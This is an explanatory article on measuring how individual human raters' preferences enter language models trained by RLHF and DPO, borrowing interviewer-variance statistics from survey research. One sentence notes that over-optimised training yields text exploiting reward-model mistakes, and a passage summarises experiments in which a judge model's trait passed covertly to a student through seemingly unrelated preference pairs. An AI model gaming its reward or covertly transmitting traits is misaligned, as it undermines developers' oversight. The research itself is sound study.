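# Measuring how individual raters shape models trained on human preferences

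## How a rater's judgements enter a model

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Later, people called raters read answers the model has written and choose the ones they think are better. The company uses these recorded choices, called preference data, to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. Raters differ in their choices. One likes short answers, another marks everything down, and many share the outlook of their country or generation. A rater effect is the part of a judgement that would change if another rater judged the same answers under the same conditions. Survey researchers have long studied a similar effect called interviewer variance, the variation in recorded answers that comes from who asked the questions. To measure how much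 of a model's behaviour comes from rater effects, one first has to know how a single choice influences the model during training.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user says their sourdough loaf came out dense and asks what went wrong. The model writes two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that the dough probably needed longer to ferment and should rise further next time. Answer B offers sympathy, gives the same diagnosis, and then adds 300 words on other possible causes, such as a sluggish starter or a cold kitchen. One rater, Marta, picks B because it is kind and leaves nothing out. Another rater, Joel, picks A because he would have stopped reading B halfway.

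According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a record of such a choice usually contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Marta's and Joel's records contain the same two answers, but the one Marta preferred is the one Joel rejected.

To get from records to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out for language models. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unobserved score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

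$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives B a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

A reward model is a second model that estimates the scores. Developers often make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and attaching a part that returns a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising

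$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the fit becomes an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. B is longer and warmer than A, so choices like Marta's raise the weights on length and warmth, and choices like Joel's lower them. The same weights then apply when somebody asks about tax.

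Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before they score answers. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one of its open models, NVIDIA trained a large model to reason through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then give each a helpfulness score and rank them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. Their training data still included human comparisons, so the change of format does not remove the raters' influence.

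### From a score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Pushed too far, this produces text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The new model $\pi$ is the one that maximises

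$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The division by $\tau$ affects how strongly raters' preferences shape the model. When $\tau$ is small, the penalty is weak, and a modest majority among raters can produce nearly uniform behaviour. Suppose a model can give only answers A and B, and initially gives each half the time. If 60% of judgements favour B, the fitted score gap is about 0.41. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives B 60% of the time, matching the judgements. With $\tau = 0.1$,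 it gives B 98% of the time. If only 40% of the raters had favoured B, the model with $\tau = 0.1$ would have given B about 2% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real training stops short of the exact optimum and real models choose among countless answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

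$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

A and B answer the same prompt, so $\tau \log Z(x)$ is identical for both and drops out of the gap. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

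Marta's choice now acts on the language model directly. It raises the probability of B, relative to where B started, against that of A.

### Where the rater drops out

Both training formulas use the index $i$ for comparisons and have no index for raters. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula implicitly treats all raters as having the same preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the estimated reward and produce a model poorly matched to the population it should serve.

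Suppose that on pairs like the sourdough one, Marta's own score gap is +2 in favour of the long answer and Joel's is −1, so she picks the long answer 88% of the time and he picks it 27% of the time. If they judge equally many pairs, pooling their judgements gives a rate of 57% and a fitted gap of 0.30, a mild preference for long answers that neither of them has. If Marta judges four fifths of the pairs, the gap rises to 1.14, even though nobody decided to give her more influence.

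Some information may be lost even earlier. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a separate step between rating and reward modelling, in which developers combine several raters' judgements of the same answers, for instance by majority vote. After a majority vote, a pair on which three raters split two to one looks the same as a pair on which all three agreed.

Statistical models can account for differences between raters. One method that Liu and colleagues review multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a number $\beta_j$ for rater $j$. If $\beta_j$ is large, the rater's choices closely follow the common scores; if it is near zero, the rater chooses almost at random. This captures care or expertise, but as long as $\beta_j$ is positive for every rater, it cannot represent one rater liking long answers and another disliking them. Personalised reward models can,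 because they let the weights on an answer's features, such as length, vary with information about the rater.

### Four things that leakage can mean

The claim that rater identity leaks into a model covers several different claims. They are easiest to separate if raters give each answer a score. Write the score that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ as

$$s_{ij} = q_i + a_j + (g_{k(j)} + u_j)\,f_i + e_{ij}$$

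Here $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $f_i$ is the amount of some feature such as length, and $e_{ij}$ is transient error. The other terms are specific to the rater.

The term $a_j$ is severity, a rater's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than others do. It cancels when one rater compares A and B directly, because the rater is equally strict with both. It remains when a company trains on raw scores or builds pairs from different people's scores. If Joel, who is strict, gives A a 5 and Marta, who is generous, gives B an 8, part of B's three-point lead comes from the difference in their severity.

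Rater-specific taste, $u_j$, is how much more or less than average rater $j$ rewards a feature such as length. Comparing two answers does not remove this taste, because the answers differ in length. Individual tastes tend to cancel out when many raters do equal shares of the work, but may not when there are only a handful.

The term $g_{k(j)}$ is the taste that a rater shares with a group $k$, such as an age band, a nationality or a political camp. Adding a thousand raters from the same group averages out their individual quirks but leaves their shared taste unchanged. To dilute that taste, a company has to hire raters from other groups or reweight the ones it has.

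The fourth meaning concerns traits that the trained model shows on topics nobody rated, so it has no term in the equation. If raters reward warmth in answers about bread, for example, the model may become warmer about tax as well. In experiments where a language model does the judging, a trait has also spread through seemingly unrelated comparisons. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, told a judge model that it loved a certain animal and had it compare lists of numbers written by a second model. They trained the second model on the resulting pairs and then asked for its favourite animal. Its preference moved towards the judge's animal, and away from it when they swapped the preferred and rejected lists, though the effect was weak for one of the three animals.

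Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger version with reinforcement learning, in 48 combinations of student model, text type, animal pair and way of giving the judge its trait. They found transfer in 17 of them at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were small. The shift they use to illustrate the size changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families, which is evidence against expecting it from human raters, who resemble the student even less. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who picked out preference pairs that looked unrelated to a trait and found that DPO on those pairs produced the trait in several different models. But they used a model's outputs to pick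 the pairs, which is a far more precise way of selecting them than a person's taste. None of these experiments tested whether a human rater's own traits can pass to a model this way, so the effect is possible but has not been measured for people.

### Error, and real differences in quality

A rater might prefer answer B on Tuesday and answer A on Friday. Asking the same person twice reveals this random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that not every disagreement between two raters reflects a difference in taste. Judgements of "slightly better" were unstable enough that the researchers left them out of their later tests.

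Random error shrinks the gaps between scores without shifting them towards any rater's preferences. If a fifth of choices were coin tosses, a true gap of 1 would show up as 0.78. But some unstable answers aren't random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes people who have no preference and answer because the task requires it from people who form one on the spot based on whatever stands out. Length stands out when two answers are shown side by side. A preference formed this way could look stable on one rating screen and disappear on another.

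Raters also differ in how well they can judge quality. If B had wrongly blamed the salt, every rater who knows bread would prefer A, and replacing one competent baker with another would change nothing. Raters who do not bake might still prefer B, especially if it sounded confident. By the definition above, that difference is a rater effect, but it comes from knowledge, so removing all rater effects from a dataset would remove some expertise along with the bias. As Coyne argues, which differences count as error depends on what the raters are for. Disagreement is noise when raters stand in for the designers, but when they report a community's standards, the developer wants to know how their answers vary.

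### Who the raters are in 2026

Developers disclose what kinds of people they use more readily than how many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages crowd workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but not how many there are or where they live. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. It also mentions user chats and data from Google's own workforce, but does not say who expressed the preferences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex users, data from vendors, and examples of knowledge work made with experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for preference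 judgements. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is no more specific, referring to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

The open dataset MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 pairs of answers with four judgements each, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. The judgements came from a pool of 227 people. For Community Alignment, another open dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made a median of 67 comparisons each and were told to rely solely on their own opinion. Chatbot users also act as raters when the chatbot shows them two answers side by side and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models some of these users as attentive, and so likely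 to prefer the answer from the stronger of two models, and others as casual, choosing more or less at random.

Other models now do much of the scoring during training, though they often depend directly or indirectly on human choices. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on HelpSteer3 (an open preference dataset), votes from the public comparison site LMArena and synthetic safety data, and used the same mixture again for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* still reported using RLHF with a generative reward model, and its data included newly collected preferences.

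Outsiders often cannot trace any of this back to individual raters because the released data lacks the necessary detail. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that researchers often release only one combined label per item, or leave out the raters' social background. Many open preference datasets also lack rater identifiers, according to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). HelpSteer2 is one of them, so the researchers had to treat each position in the list of judgements as if it were one person. If the third judgement came from Marta on one item and Joel on the next, the habits measured for that position would be a blend of theirs. MultiPref does include identifiers, so analysts can group its judgements by rater.

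## What survey research learned about interviewers

For much of the twentieth century, surveys depended on interviewers who read out questions and wrote down the replies, and two interviewers could get different results from similar people. Statisticians spent decades working out how to detect and measure this interviewer variance, and how much it reduces precision. Almost the same calculations apply to raters, but a large rater variance can mean something quite different from a large interviewer variance.

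### From Rice to Kish

The sociologist Stuart Rice described interviewer bias in a 1929 article, *Contagious Bias in the Interview*. Several interviewers had asked destitute men how they became poor. One interviewer, who supported prohibition, recorded drink as the cause unusually often, while a socialist interviewer more often recorded industrial conditions. Rice called the bias contagious because the men's own explanations also tended to match the interviewer's views.

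A comparison like Rice's proves little unless the interviewers spoke to similar men. In *Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute*, P. C. Mahalanobis (1946) described a way to make such comparisons fair, which he had developed for large crop surveys. He drew two or more subsamples by the same method, so each could give a valid estimate for the whole region, and had different teams survey them. Suppose one team finds jute on 30% of the land and another finds it on 36%, when chance differences between the subsamples would usually separate the figures by only a point or two. Most of the gap must then come from the teams. Statisticians call such subsamples interpenetrating because they cover the same region.

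The US Census Bureau applied the idea to people in 1950 when, according to an official history that the National Academies quote, it varied its procedures in ten district offices in Ohio and Michigan. In four districts, it assigned work to enumerators, the census's interviewers, so that it could study how answers varied between them. In the other six, it tried alternative procedures, including forms that households filled in themselves. Enumerators affected the answers to difficult factual questions, the kind that require people to search their memory or do sums about the past.

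These findings gave the Bureau a reason to have households fill in census forms themselves instead of answering an enumerator's questions, and in 1960 it asked households across most of the country to do so. It also had other reasons. The National Academies' *Envisioning the 2020 Census* (2010) lists an earlier test of self-completed forms, in Little Rock in 1948, which provided information on response rates and comparative costs. The 1950 experiment therefore contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much.

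The Bureau's statisticians also learned that, for certain questions, a fairly small survey with careful training and follow-up could be the most accurate source available (*Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, 1951). Better answers often more than made up for the smaller sample.

In 1961 the statisticians Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad proposed a general model of the problem. Some errors are independent from one household to the next and average out as a survey grows. Others are correlated because an enumerator misreads a question the same way at every household, and adding households to that enumerator's round does not average them out. The usual formulas for a survey's margin of error leave out the correlated errors and so make the results look more reliable than they are. A year later Leslie Kish studied interviewer effects on attitude questions and expressed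 them as a share of total variance, so that they could be compared across questions and surveys.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Kish's share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Write $V_b$ for the variance between interviewers, meaning how far their long-run average results differ, and $V_w$ for the variance among answers that one interviewer collects. Then

$$\rho = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

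An ICC of 0 means that it makes no difference who asked, and an ICC of 1 means that each interviewer gets the same answer from every respondent. The ICC is also the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer collected.

Now let $J$ interviewers do $m$ interviews each and take the average of all $Jm$ answers. The variation within interviewers shrinks with the number of answers, while the variation between them shrinks only with the number of interviewers:

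$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{V_b}{J} + \frac{V_w}{Jm} = \frac{V_b + V_w}{Jm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is the variance that $Jm$ unrelated answers would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated answers that would be equally informative.

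The workload $m$ multiplies the ICC, so even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the variance. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, give the example of an ICC of 0.02 with 50 interviews per interviewer, which nearly doubles the variance and increases the standard error by 40%.

### How large the effects are

Olson and colleagues report that ICCs in the survey literature range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Much of the evidence comes from telephone surveys, where a central office can easily assign phone numbers to interviewers at random. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, examined nine such surveys from a six-year period. The average ICC in each survey was between 0.002 and 0.02. With 50 interviews per interviewer,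 these averages give design effects between 1.10 and 1.98.

Groves and Magilavy also found that most surveys used too few interviewers, 30 to 40, to give a stable ICC for any one question. With so few people, a high ICC for a single question may be mostly chance. They therefore pooled estimates across questions and surveys, and the pooled values were somewhat lower than those in earlier studies.

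Face-to-face surveys are harder to study because an interviewer usually works in one neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Schnell and Kreuter (2003), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, addressed this in a German survey on fear of crime. They randomly divided the addresses in each small area between survey institutes, which sent their own interviewers. Their analysis covered 2,280 respondents, 264 interviewers and 118 questions. The median design effect was about 2.0 (reported as its square root, 1.43), so for a typical question the survey was about as precise as an unclustered one half its size. On average, interviewers accounted for 77% of the clustering and neighbourhoods for the rest.

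The share varied with the question, from about 13% for home ownership, because owners live near other owners, to an average of 84% for sensitive questions, such as whether someone had been a victim of crime. It averaged 69% for non-sensitive questions. Schnell and Kreuter had expected interviewers to matter most where respondents had no settled answer and looked to the interviewer for help, but they found only a slight difference between difficult and easy questions. Groves and Magilavy saw little difference between factual and attitude questions. Nobody has found a dependable rule for which questions are vulnerable, so researchers have to calculate the design effect for each question.

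*The anchoring method*, a paper on the Statistics Canada website, cites far higher ICCs of about 0.30 for biometric measurements, which would mean a design effect of about 15 if each interviewer did 50 interviews. It also reports that in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a huge annual telephone survey on health sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control, interviewers inflated the variance of estimates such as a state's average self-rated health by a factor of 10 or more. Researchers had published over a thousand papers using the data, and a 2015 review found no evidence that any substantial proportion of them allowed for this. The factor may be somewhat too high, because it was estimated with a simple method that can count differences between respondents as differences between interviewers. Even a factor of 5, though, would have more than doubled the standard errors.

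### A hundred raters

Raters can have much larger workloads than interviewers. Suppose 100 raters make 1,000 comparisons each, and a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. Assume an ICC of 0.05, which is above the typical interviewer value but well inside the published range. The design effect is

$$1 + (1{,}000 - 1) \times 0.05 = 50.95$$

The 100,000 comparisons are then about as informative as 1,960 comparisons, each from a different person. If the true rate is near one half, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The correct figure is 1.13 points, seven times as large.

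Collecting more from the same people barely helps. Rearranging the formula gives the effective sample size as

$$\frac{Jm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{J}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}$$

As $m$ grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the expression approaches $J/\rho$. With 100 raters and an ICC of 0.05, the ceiling is 2,000, however many comparisons they make.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
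|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.95 | 1,681 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50.95 | 1,963 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500.95 | 1,996 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 5.95 | 16,807 |

A developer who spread the same 100,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters would have more than eight times the information about this preference. Uneven workloads reduce the information. If 20 of the 100 raters did 80% of the work, the ceiling would drop from 2,000 to about 615.

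MultiPref contains roughly 41,800 judgements, an average of about 184 per rater. If the ICC for some preference were 0.05 and every rater had made the same number of judgements, the effective sample size for that preference would be about 4,100.

These figures concern an average, and a reward model learns much more than one average. Each feature of an answer has its own ICC, just as each survey question does. Raters may disagree a great deal about length and hardly at all about whether a sum is correct. Extra comparisons from the same people cannot settle how much people in general like long answers, but they remain useful for other purposes, such as covering new topics.

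The calculation also treats the 100 raters as a sample from a larger group whose preferences the developer cares about. If the developer wanted only the views of those 100 people, the differences between them would add no uncertainty.

### Interviewer or respondent?

Survey researchers who write about training data have compared raters to both interviewers and respondents. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list "annotator effects" as the counterpart of interviewer effects in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, slides for a course at a conference of American pollsters. But in *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare rating to a web survey that people complete on their own, without an interviewer. In that comparison, the rater is the respondent.

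The difference matters because an interviewer records somebody else's answer. If a woman tells an interviewer that she is afraid to walk home at night, the interviewer's job is to write that down, and anything the interviewer adds is error. When Marta prefers the long, kind answer about sourdough, the preference is her own, so there is no one else's answer for her to distort. If the developer asked for her opinion, the way it differs from the average is part of what the developer wanted to collect.

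Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recognize this in their discussion of remedies. One way to make a dataset depend less on who took part is to train raters until they all judge alike. Pollsters don't want to do that to respondents, because a poll is meant to measure their differences. An ICC of zero would be ideal for interviewers, but for raters judging a matter of taste it would be suspicious, since it might mean that the instructions had overridden everyone's opinion.

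The design effect still applies despite the web-survey comparison. A pollster who asked 100 people 1,000 questions each would collect many answers but still have a sample of only 100 people. The formula and the ceiling of 2,000 are the same whether raters differ because of error or sincere opinion, but the remedy is different. Better instructions and training can reduce error, but if the differences are sincere opinions, the developer needs more raters, chosen with more care.

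Neither comparison always fits. Survey questions are mostly about the respondent, while raters mostly judge something outside themselves, and some of those judgements have right answers. A rater who approves a false claim about salt in bread is acting more like a careless interviewer than a voter, though the same rater can act like a voter on another item within the hour.

A form that replaces interviewers also influences the answers. The 2026 slides describe an experiment in which people labelled tweets using five versions of the same task. The share marked as offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across versions, and the share marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%. A developer who used only one version could not detect this effect from the ICC, because the form would shift all the raters' labels in the same direction.

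### Telling error from opinion

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to separate the two kinds of variance with data. They used 500 sentence pairs for which four raters had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, the same raters reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

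This gave the researchers two definitions of error. The first was a label that differed from the consensus, and the second was a label that the rater who gave it rejected on review. Under the first definition, the four raters were much alike, and their differences made up about 2% of the variance on the statistical model's scale. Under the second, they differed much more, and the figure was about 30%. Both percentages are calculated from the variances that Chew and colleagues report.

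Chew and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that the raters held stable individual interpretations, and that the idea of a single correct label fits this task poorly. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. When they modelled who approved whose labels, the variance between reviewers was 1.16, while the variance between the people who wrote the labels was only 0.02. Some raters approved labels more readily than others, which looks like a difference in severity and could produce much of the 30% even if all four read the sentences the same way.

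A smaller component, with a variance of 0.23, reflected particular pairs of raters who agreed more or less than their general habits would predict. This is better evidence of differing interpretations, though Chew and colleagues caution that raters may also agree because they share a shortcut or training. Four raters is also a very small sample, given that Groves and Magilavy found even 30 to 40 interviewers too few for a stable estimate.

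### When the pool itself is unrepresentative

The design effect describes how much an estimate would vary from one set of raters to another drawn from the same pool. It doesn't capture preferences that the whole pool shares, and adding raters from that pool won't reduce their influence. Pollsters deal with this by weighting responses. If women are half the population but two thirds of the respondents, each man's answer counts for more.

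In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this for training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half were less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One set of data had six judgements per tweet from each half. Another had only three from the half more likely to call tweets offensive. They trained small models, called classifiers, on each set to estimate the chance that people will find a tweet offensive.

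With the unbalanced data, the classifiers' estimates differed from the true rates, and the error grew with the difference between the two halves. This error barely affected a standard accuracy score, which checks only whether a tweet falls on the right side of a yes-or-no line. Many tweets stay on the same side when the estimate moves.

The researchers then copied each of the three judgements from the under-represented half, which brought the total back to twelve, and the estimates became about as good as those from the balanced data. Copying did not work for hate speech across the full set of tweets, perhaps because so few of the labels were positive. It also adds no information. By Kish's standard formula for weighted samples, the twelve judgements are worth about eight independent ones, fewer than the nine that people made. Weighting reduces bias but adds some variance, and it works only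 for traits that the developer has recorded.

Machine-learning researchers typically make no such correction, according to the 2026 slides. They often collect about three judgements per item, which is too few to represent a population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that the raters of each item don't have to be representative, provided that the dataset as a whole represents the population's views. Whether it does depends on which raters see which items. If older raters judged most of the medical questions and younger raters judged most of the jokes, the whole pool could match the population perfectly while the model learnt mainly older people's preferences about medicine and younger people's preferences about humour.

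## Assigning items so that rater effects can be seen

When different raters judge different topics, nobody can tell afterwards whether a low score came from a strict rater or a poor answer. Collecting more scores the same way won't help. The developer has to decide who will judge what before collection starts, and make at least part of the assignment random.

### A strict rater or bad answers

Suppose Joel, who is strict, and Ines, who is neither strict nor generous, each give 100 answers a score out of ten. Joel gets answers of ordinary quality and Ines gets weak ones.

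| Rater | Average quality of own answers | Severity | Average score | Average score on Joel's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | 7 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ines | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The developer sees only the average score, which is 5 for both. The two-point difference in severity would appear if Ines judged Joel's answers as well. Leaving taste aside, the gap between two raters' averages is

$$\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (\bar{q}_1 - \bar{q}_2) + \text{error}$$

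where $a$ is severity and $\bar{q}$ is the average quality of the answers a rater received. More scores shrink the error but leave severity and quality mixed together. If chance decides who gets which answers, the quality gap is zero on average, and its likely size is easy to work out. With a standard deviation of two points in quality and 100 answers each, luck would typically produce a gap of about 0.28. A gap of two points would then have to come from the raters.

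A rater's severity cancels out when she compares two answers directly, but her taste can still be confused with the effect of the items she was assigned. Suppose Marta is a nurse and the company sends her health questions, where the longer answer is often better because it includes the necessary warnings. She will usually choose the longer answer even if she doesn't prefer length itself.

When raters write their own prompts or pick their own tasks, differences between raters get mixed up with differences between items. Someone who writes curt prompts, for example, may get curt answers and mark them down. Companies create the same problem when they route items by skill, language or shift. In telephone surveys, interviewers on day shifts tend to reach older people, and a rater who works nights might likewise get questions from users on another continent. Language is the hardest case, because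 Italian answers can't be randomly assigned to someone who reads only French.

### Four designs

A developer who can collect 100,000 judgements from 100 raters could allocate those judgements in several ways, listed here from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Design | Who judges what | Different items covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater judges every item | 1,000 items, 100 judgements each | 1,000 |
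| Random subsets with overlap | Each item goes to four raters drawn at random | 25,000 |
| Randomised common block | Everyone judges the same 50 random items; the rest follow normal routing | 95,050 |
| No randomisation | Each item goes to one rater who suits it | 100,000 |

When every rater judges every item, any two raters can be compared on the same items. But this limits how many items can be covered, and a reward model trained on 1,000 items would learn little about the range of things people ask.

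Assigning each rater a random subset of items makes raters' averages comparable even without overlap. Mahalanobis used this design, called interpenetrated assignment, for crops. Overlap also lets us see when two raters disagree about the same answer, but it has to connect the whole workforce. If the day and night teams each share items only among themselves, we can't use the overlap to compare the teams.

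A common block uses only 5% of the budget in this example and leaves normal routing unchanged. But 50 items can't cover every topic. A rater who is strict about recipes may be lenient about contract law, and raters who recognise the block as a test may take more care over it.

### What the public datasets can show

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 36,400 ratings from 104 people. This part of the dataset, DICES-350, shows differences in severity about as clearly as any design can. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, the full set takes nearly 12 hours, which may be why few datasets have every rater judge every item. The rule that removed raters who gave every conversation the same label is debatable, because someone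 who sincerely found all 350 safe would look just like someone who clicked without reading.

The larger part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. The 173 raters, from India and the United States, each saw only a subset of the conversations. The paper leaves the details to the dataset's release, so anyone who wants to compare these raters should check there whether the subsets were assigned at random.

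In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also had all 100 raters score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Because the raters scored prompts instead of answers, the study could collect more judgements from each person. However, both datasets concern safety, so a rater's severity in them may not carry over to ordinary questions unrelated to safety.

Datasets of preferences between answers have weaker designs. MultiPref's four judgements per pair allow fair comparisons among the people who saw that pair. But its experts have degrees in the field of the prompt, so it is hard to separate a chemist's rating habits from the quality of the chemistry answers without checking the other three judgements. *ResponseRank* trained on one of the four judgements per pair, drawn at random, to imitate ordinary preference data, in which no two people judge the same pair.

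Overlap is also much less useful without rater identifiers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, raters chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Since HelpSteer2 has no identifiers, nobody can tell whether this disagreement was spread across raters or came mostly from a few unusual ones.

Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, and its median rater completed 26 conversations. That is enough to study individual taste, but overlap alone doesn't guarantee that prompts were assigned to raters at random. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, so a difference between Italian and American raters, for example, may partly be a difference between Italian and English answers. No assignment of raters can show who likes warmth if the two answers being compared are equally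 warm. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the answers that models give by default are too alike to reveal such preferences, so the researchers built the dataset using a sampling method that produces more varied answers.

PRISM has no random assignment of prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold about six conversations each with language models. Participants chose whether each conversation would be about anything, their values or something controversial, and then wrote their own prompts. This suited the purpose of learning what different people want to talk about as well as what they like, but it means a low average score could come from a strict rater or from one who asked hard questions.

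Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some identity traits predicted a participant's choice of topic, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. Rater and topic are therefore partly confounded. The problem gets worse after the first turn, because the model a participant scored highest supplied the rest of the conversation, so earlier scores determined which answers that person saw later. PRISM does allow fair comparisons within one person's opening turn, where up to four models answered the same prompt. It is less useful for studying preferences about length, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words.

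### When nobody randomised

Survey researchers often inherit data in which interviewers chose their respondents or each worked in one place. *The anchoring method* (Elliott, West and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate interviewer effects from such data. It uses facts about respondents that interviewers can hardly influence, such as age, to estimate how much interviewers' results would differ only because they spoke to different people.

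They tried it on the 2012 data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, the large US telephone survey on health, in four steps:

1. They chose four facts about each respondent: age, sex, whether the person had a college degree and whether the person was white. These are the anchoring variables.
2. They used an ordinary regression to predict from these facts how respondents would rate their own health on a five-point scale. The prediction, $p_{ij}$ for respondent $i$ of interviewer $j$, is the anchor.
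3. They fitted one model to the anchor and the recorded answer $y_{ij}$ together:

$$p_{ij} = \mu_1 + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad y_{ij} = \mu_2 + b_j + \eta_{ij}$$

4. They calculated how much the interviewer effects $b_j$ inflated the variance of each state's average.

Only the recorded answer has an interviewer term. The residuals $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ may be correlated for the same respondent, and the method depends on this correlation. If a day-shift interviewer reaches many older people, those respondents' predicted health is low, and the correlation lowers the model's estimate of their recorded health too. The model attributes to the interviewer only the part of the difference that the anchor doesn't explain.

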